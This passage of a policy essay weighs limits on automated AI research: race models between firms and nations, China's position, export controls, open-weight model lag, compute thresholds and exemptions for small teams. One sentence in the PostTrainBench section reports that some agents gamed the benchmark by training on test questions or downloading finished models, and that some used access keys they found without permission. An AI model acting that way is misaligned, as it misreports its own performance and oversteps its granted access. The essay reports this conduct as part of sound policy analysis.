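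It arises only when *r* is between 0.5 and 1. If *r* is below 0.5, both players gain from starting, even if they both start. If *r* is above 1, starting hurts whichever player does it, so each would wait even if the other started.

In the second version, the risks don't add up at all. Perhaps self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second attempt then adds no danger to the first. The payoffs when *r* is 1.5 are:

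| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| A waits | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Now A prefers to wait if B waits, because 0 is better than −0.5. But if B starts, A prefers to start too, because the danger is already there and starting at least gives A the benefit. There are two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both start. In either one, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

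Conitzer compares this situation to two tenants sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Either would avoid candles if they lived there alone, but once one tenant lights a candle, the other has little reason to sit in the dark. He thinks they would most likely get into this position out of habit, because they had always lit smaller candles safely. AI companies may likewise expect each other to push ahead because they always have.

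Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. If a second attempt added half as much risk as the first, a player would still start after its rival did unless *r* was above 2.

The objection relies on a penalty for being the only player left behind, which the game does not include. Take the first version with *r* at 1.5, where both players would wait, and suppose that being left behind lowers a player's payoff by a further 1. If its rival starts, a player then gets −2 by starting and −2.5 by waiting, so it starts too, but it still prefers to wait if its rival waits. Fear of falling behind can therefore turn a case in which nobody would start into one in which each side needs assurance that the other will wait. This makes the objection a good argument for verification and agreements, but it doesn't show that racing is unavoidable.

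Fudenberg and Koh study a similar problem over time. In their model, two firms constantly adjust how fast they improve their AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the firms might race or pace themselves, and at high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium.

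The model also shows when both firms would profit from pacing. Suppose their profits grow at a rate *G* when both race, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of their top speed. Starting from the point where AI and safety are level, pacing together is at least as profitable as racing together if the effective risk of disaster is at least (1 − *g*) × *G*. With profit growth of 10% a year and safety moving at half speed, this threshold is 5% a year. Even when pacing benefits both firms, each might be tempted to break away. But the firms in this model care only about their own profits, and restraint would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

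Firms also find it harder to pace themselves when they can hide their newest models, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), similarly finds that when the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium in the paper's model ends in disaster.

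Better monitoring usually helps, but somewhat faster monitoring can discourage any firm from stopping first. Clark explains in *Import AI 468* that each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, and a modest gain in speed can make waiting for that confirmation more attractive. Much faster monitoring removes this problem.

Rival companies have said that they might hold back. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all voiced support after Amodei called for pacing. But these statements don't guarantee restraint. ABC News pointed out in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic came despite Amodei's calls.

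### Whether China would hold back

Chinese leaders often say they want AI to stay under control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 against reckless competition among countries. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

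China has also made some commitments. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on a red line that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Chinese companies signed frontier safety commitments at a summit in Seoul the same year, according to Fist and colleagues. China also set up its own AI safety institute, whose leaders include Andrew Yao, one of the scientists who signed the Beijing statement.

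MIRI wants an international agreement, so it has an interest in presenting China as a willing partner, and it quotes only encouraging statements. None of them proposes a limit on automated AI research. A country that is behind also has a reason to favour rules that slow the leader. The agreement on nuclear weapons is better evidence, but neither country had to give up a commercial advantage to make it.

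Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies are racing. ChinaTalk cites signs that they rush out new models, and the large distillation campaigns show how hard some are trying to catch up. The paper from ByteDance and others that proposed a five-level scale of self-improvement treated automated research as a source of competitive advantage.

The United States isn't holding back either. In July, Anthropic urged tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Chinese officials could reasonably take this as a sign that American companies want a slowdown only after securing their lead.

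The two governments are at least talking, and Fist and colleagues want them to use the AI dialogue planned for September 2026 to write joint guidelines for automated research and discuss how to verify compliance. The planned incident hotline would help in an emergency, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds. China seems willing to discuss loss of control, but there is little evidence that it would accept a specific limit on automated research.

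### Whether falling behind would be worse

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination, and why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

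The best reply to the objection is that an uncontrolled system gives no one an advantage. If a developer loses control of its model, its own country faces the same danger as every other country.

But the reply persuades only people who think loss of control is fairly likely. A leader who puts *r* at 0.25 in Conitzer's game would still race, and would be right to do so on that assumption. A hostile government could also do great harm with a model it controlled, so the United States can't treat a Chinese lead as harmless.

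Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of *r*, which nobody can estimate well. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. Members suggested conditions ranging from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that they were imagining completely different outcomes.

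A company that races ahead could also lose the lead through theft. Fist and colleagues say AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing their models' weights. A government that stole a model capable of fully automated research could use it to build its own successors. A delay that gives a company time to secure its weights, as Anthropic intends with its next model, may therefore protect the lead better than an early start.

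### Limits that protect the lead

One answer to the objection is to make a limit conditional on what rivals do. Requiring every rival to agree gives each of them a veto, which is the flaw in Anthropic's June pledge. A government could instead tie the limit to its country's lead. For example, American developers might wait 90 days while the lead was at least six months, 60 days while it was between three and six months, and not at all below three months. This would bound how much ground developers could lose to rivals. But estimates of the lead differ by several months, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate China's progress. The rule would also loosen as the lead shrank, which is when the race would be most dangerous.

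Fist and colleagues at the IFP want to slow risky research while extending the lead. The government would identify which kinds of automated research could cause serious harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to new applications that spread the benefits of existing AI, and to work that makes further automation safer. That work could improve the models or strengthen society's defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. AI might still advance much faster than it does today.

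They would slow China's access to chips to buy time for this. The United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but they have access to only about 10 times as much. Fist and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to approved chip sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese buyers, and Chinese companies' use of American chips through cloud services. The White House claims that the developer of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, trained it on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

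Closing these gaps could add several months to the lead, and stopping distillation might add about seven more, according to an industry estimate. Fist and colleagues think the lead could grow to more than two years in the best case. A lead that long would last at least six years if waiting slowed progress by three or four months a year.

A reader of Fist and Khan's article asked whether extending America's lead contradicts the goal of slowing down, since it seems to require faster American research. The two don't have to conflict, because export controls and better security hold rivals back without speeding up American developers. New power plants and data centres, which Fist and colleagues also recommend, are harder to reconcile with that goal.

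A larger concern is that China might be less willing to agree to limits if it saw the controls as an attempt to gain a permanent advantage. Chip controls would also only delay a rival. Fist and colleagues note that the computing power needed for a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the computing power used for today's best model could match it in about two years. The United States would therefore eventually need either good defences or China's cooperation.

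AI 2040's *Plan A* aims for cooperation from the start. It proposes ways to win worldwide support for a slowdown between the United States and China that wouldn't require either to trust the other. Such an agreement would directly answer the objection because both countries would slow down together. But it would depend on verification, and Fist and colleagues report that most of the promising verification technologies don't yet have working prototypes. They suggest that intelligence agencies might have to verify compliance instead, as they have for nuclear treaties.

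Fudenberg and Koh summarise *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, as suggesting that the two countries might sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. These threats could deter an obvious attempt to race ahead, and they require less goodwill than a treaty. But automated research is hard to see from outside, so a government might attack by mistake or discover the research too late. An attack on a data centre could also start a much wider conflict.

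### Checking companies' claims instead

Ball's alternative would barely slow developers. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, he opposed safety standards for automated research because he doubted that officials could design good ones and thought such standards might well make safety worse. He wanted private expert bodies, under federal oversight, to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. Insurers could require these checks before covering a developer, so the system might not need a new law.

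Ball compares the checks to financial auditing, which costs public companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average. At that rate, a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would pay less than $50 million, and its research would hardly slow down. He acknowledges that the checks could become a box-ticking exercise, that the industry could capture the checkers, and that the cost could deter new companies.

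A more basic problem is that the checks would enforce only what a company had already promised. If its policy allowed AI to build the next model alone, the company could let it and still pass the checks. Ball's plan therefore avoids putting companies at a competitive disadvantage mainly because it sets no limit of its own. It could still make a later limit easier to agree on, since Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that companies are more likely to hold back when they can see what their rivals are doing.

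## Whether limits can reach open-weight models and academic research

A law that binds every large developer in a country could still miss open-weight models and academic research. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. University researchers publish methods for AI self-improvement that anyone can copy.

Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can make them get a signature or observe a waiting period before it starts work on a successor, because no inspector knows where the copies are or how they are being used. Users can also remove the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

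Universities are much easier to find. But they work on such a small scale that rules written for frontier developers would mostly not apply to them, and rules strict enough to cover them would burden many harmless projects.

### What small teams can now do

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The first version ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive.

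After about two weeks, the best agent could fix 50% of the bugs in a standard test, up from 20% at the start. In a comparison where the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. But Claude's weights never changed, and people had set fixed rules for choosing which agent went next. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for changing agents editable too.

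Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, had already released The AI Scientist in 2024. The system comes up with machine-learning ideas, runs small experiments and writes papers about them, at a cost its developers estimated at less than $15 per paper. In 2025, reviewers for a conference workshop gave one paper by a later version scores high enough for acceptance.

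In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published a research loop called autoresearch that runs on a single processor. An agent edits about 630 lines of training code for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if it helps, and tries again. In a post that Garry's List reproduces, Karpathy wrote that the aim was progress "indefinitely and without any of your own involvement". Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Critics said companies had automated this kind of search for years. Karpathy replied that some earlier methods, such as automated searches over model designs, were far weaker than a language model that can write any code, learn from past experiments and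 use the internet.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can post-train other models. Each agent got a base model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one Nvidia H100 chip, ten hours and a target test, such as school arithmetic or medical advice. The agent had to find data, write the training code and submit a better model. Renting the chip cost up to about $30 per attempt.

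The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched base models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers. On one narrow task, calling software functions, an agent got a model to score 89%, while the model's official version scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model, and some found access keys and used them without permission.

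Scores have since risen quickly. Clark reports that a start-up called Intology reached 44.7% by combining Claude Opus 5 with its own research software, while Opus 5 without that software scored 34.1%. When Intology went beyond the ten-hour limit and used more than 4,000 chip-hours, it scored 51.6% and beat the official version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. At the rental prices Rank and colleagues give, that would cost about $10,000 to $12,000. The comparison favors the agents, because they train a separate model for each test, while an official model must handle a wide range of tasks.

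Intology relied on a closed model from Anthropic, which could in principle have cut off its access. Small teams are becoming less dependent on such models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), Gao, Yu and colleagues turned published research into 281 practice tasks, recorded frontier models working on them, and fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model on 324 of the best sessions. The model's PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same set-up. The team, from three universities and ByteDance, has published the code and data, so others can repeat the training.

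None of these systems is a frontier model building its successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine trained no models, and the agents in autoresearch and PostTrainBench worked on models much smaller than themselves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not used their model to train a better version of itself. Peter Bentley told Live Science that a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is a rather strict standard, since better training alone could produce a much more capable model. But he is right that results from a cheap loop on a small model are little evidence that the same loop would work on a frontier one.

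### How far open-weight models lag

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put it at 4.4 months in September. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking skill. AISI's figure is four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although technical faults at the companies that host open models may exaggerate the gap in private tests.

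Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number for the gap doesn't show which abilities differ. The ability that matters here is skill at AI research, and there is little evidence on it. On PostTrainBench, the open-weight Kimi K3 scores 32.0, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 33.8 but well behind Claude Fable 5's 41.8.

A fair estimate is that open-weight models lag closed models by three to eight months overall. If a law froze closed models at their current level and open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, open-weight models would catch up within that time. In practice, catching up would probably take longer, because many open-weight developers learn from closed models and would have no new ones to learn from.

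A short waiting period is less exposed to this problem than a freeze. Suppose a closed developer releases a model two months after training ends, and an equally capable open model follows three months later. The open model arrives five months after the closed one finished training, when a 90-day wait would already be over. But under the nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project suggested, people could use the open model for AI research about four months before the closed developer could use its own.

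Fewer people can run the strongest open models than can download them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Eight top-end chips may be enough for light use. The best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the overall leader on a general index, which puts it much further behind than the four months in the article's title.

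The lag also gives regulators some warning. If a closed model showed a dangerous level of research skill in March, regulators would have until roughly June, and perhaps November, to tighten the conditions for publishing weights before anyone could download a similar model.

### Compute thresholds and fine-tuning

The table compares some small projects with the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders and Casar pause would apply. It assumes that an H100 chip performs 10^15 operations a second. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that, so the true gaps are wider. The university cluster is an illustrative example.

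| Project | Operations, at most | Times below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| One autoresearch experiment: 5 minutes on one chip | 3 × 10^17 | 33 million |
| One PostTrainBench attempt: 10 hours on one chip | 3.6 × 10^19 | 280,000 |
| Intology's longer run: 4,000 chip-hours | 1.4 × 10^22 | 700 |
| A university cluster: 100 chips for 30 days | 2.6 × 10^23 | 39 |

A training compute threshold of 10^25 operations covers the largest developers but almost no academic work. It also does not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites only its own code and so uses no training compute.

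Fine-tuning is the difficult case because the outcome depends on which computation the law counts. If it counts only new computation, a student with one chip is far below the threshold even when fine-tuning the strongest open-weight model. If it also counts the computation used to train the original model, the student may be over the threshold as soon as fine-tuning starts.

The Sanders and Casar bill seems to take the second approach, because its pause covers fine-tuning. A hospital could not adapt a large open model to its own records, even on a single machine. The bill would probably not cover the model that Gao and colleagues trained. That model uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and by a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. If its original developer used 30 trillion tokens, training took about 5.4 × 10^23 operations (6 × 3 ×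 10^9 × 3 × 10^13). The threshold is almost 20 times higher. The bill could therefore forbid harmless changes to large models while permitting a small model that trains others about as well as GPT-5.5 does.

As methods improve, models below a fixed threshold also become more capable. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling tenfold a year, as Fist and colleagues think it may, the university cluster in the table could match today's 10^25-operation model in about 19 months. The bill would let the head of the new department adjust the threshold annually, The Standard reports, but cutting it tenfold each year would bring the cluster under the law in less than two years. A regulator would have to choose between leaving stronger models unregulated and licensing university departments.

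### Duties before release

No one can refuse a request to use an open-weight model once it is published, so the natural time to place a duty on the original developer is before release. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, has shown what this might involve. Clark reports that before releasing its open-weight model Inkling, the company ran its own tests and had four outside organisations run others. It also fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, to find out what a malicious user could get from them. These versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models already gave.

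The tests Clark lists include loss of control but not skill at AI research. A law could add a test of that skill, perhaps one like PostTrainBench, but a single score before release would not be enough. Gao and colleagues more than doubled a published model's score with fine-tuning, and Intology added more than ten points to a model's score without changing its weights. Testers should therefore train the model for research and give it good tools before measuring it, then leave a margin for methods nobody has invented yet.

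Thinking Machines is also considering releasing models in stages. Customers would first use a model on the company's servers, then fine-tune it there, and only later download the weights. A law could make these stages a mandatory waiting period, giving researchers time to look for dangerous uses while the developer could still switch the model off.

Such duties would fall on few companies, because few can afford to train a strong model and give it away. An American law would not cover the Chinese developers who currently matter most. Tom's Hardware reports that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and had open weights in August 2026. By Raschka's figures, the models the law did cover would be almost three months behind the best Chinese one. The law could forbid American companies to host an untested foreign model, but it could not remove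 copies people already had.

The testing would delay useful releases, and some models would never appear. Users would lose the low price of open-weight models, along with the ability to keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model freely, and use it without the risk that the supplier will withdraw it.

### Clouds, grants and journals

The largest open models need so many chips that most people who want to use them for research have to rent the hardware. Cloud providers could ask heavy users who they are and what they are running. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers in January 2024. If providers questioned anyone who used more than 10^23 operations in a month, roughly what 100 H100s perform at 40% of full speed, they would rarely have to question a doctoral student, but they would also have missed Intology's use of 4,000 chip-hours.

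Universities and companies with their own chips would escape these checks, as would customers of clouds in other countries. People can also train a model across many sites, as in the 72-billion-parameter run reported in *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026). A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses, but it can't tell whether an AI system is directing the work without reading confidential code. For small projects, the company that supplies the model may be better placed to check. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Intology's agent both ran on Claude, so Anthropic could have noticed unusual activity, but this would not work with open-weight models.

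Grant conditions reach academics more directly, much as the NIH's rules did for recombinant DNA. A funder could require teams working on self-improvement to isolate their agents, record every change and have a person review it. This needn't be a large burden. Zhang and colleagues already ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and kept a full history of them. Their acknowledgements name Canadian institutions, the American philanthropy Schmidt Futures and a private donor, but no US government agency, so conditions on federal research grants would probably not have applied to them. Grant conditions also wouldn't reach Karpathy, Intology or ByteDance.

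Journals and conferences could discourage researchers from publishing everything needed to copy a system. For example, Gao and colleagues could have reported their results but shared the recorded sessions only with researchers they had vetted. Zhang and colleagues planned a mild version of this by leaving out any component that gave agents elevated access to a computer. Current practice in the field mostly favours openness. Field and colleagues report that the ICML conference included a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026.

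A norm of this kind would affect researchers who want credit for a conference paper, but it wouldn't stop anyone from posting code online. It would also make results harder to check, which is a serious drawback because outsiders can already verify little of what the large developers claim about automated research.

### Whether to exempt small teams

The simplest option is to exempt research from the limit. The main argument against an exemption is that the exempt work is getting more powerful. The best published PostTrainBench score rose from 9.9% for a model released in September 2025 to 44.7% about a year later, on the same single chip. If the cost of dangerous research keeps falling, an exemption that is harmless today could eventually cover the work the law was meant to prevent.

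Applying limits to everyone would be very intrusive. Some researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought that enforcing red lines would probably take "authoritarian levels of control or unjustifiable surveillance". That seems exaggerated for a few companies with enormous data centres, but it fairly describes what policing experiments on single chips would take. Academics in the study were also more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI, so many of them would see little reason for the paperwork.

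If a licence were required, Anthropic could hire staff to handle the application, but a three-person laboratory might drop its project. Useful work would then go undone, and the public would know less about automated research. PostTrainBench, for example, came mainly from academics in Tübingen, and OpenAI has since used a shorter version of it to evaluate GPT-5.6.

The case for exempting small teams is stronger for now, but the exemption should depend on what they do rather than where they work. If the law exempted universities as such, a company could move its riskiest experiments into a joint project with one. A better rule would exempt any team that stays below a modest compute limit and does not work on a frontier model. A frontier developer would still need approval to use a published self-improvement method. The law would then control the method where it could do the most harm, without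 stopping anyone from inventing or publishing it.

A compute limit would leave a gap if small models became dangerous by themselves. Lawmakers could require a review once a model that runs on one server matches the research skill at which closed developers first needed approval. They might then lower the limit or tighten the rules for releasing models, but neither would affect weights people had already downloaded. Governments would have to rely on defences against what those models could do, such as more secure software and faster detection of engineered viruses. Because these defences take a long time to build, governments would need to start well before the review.
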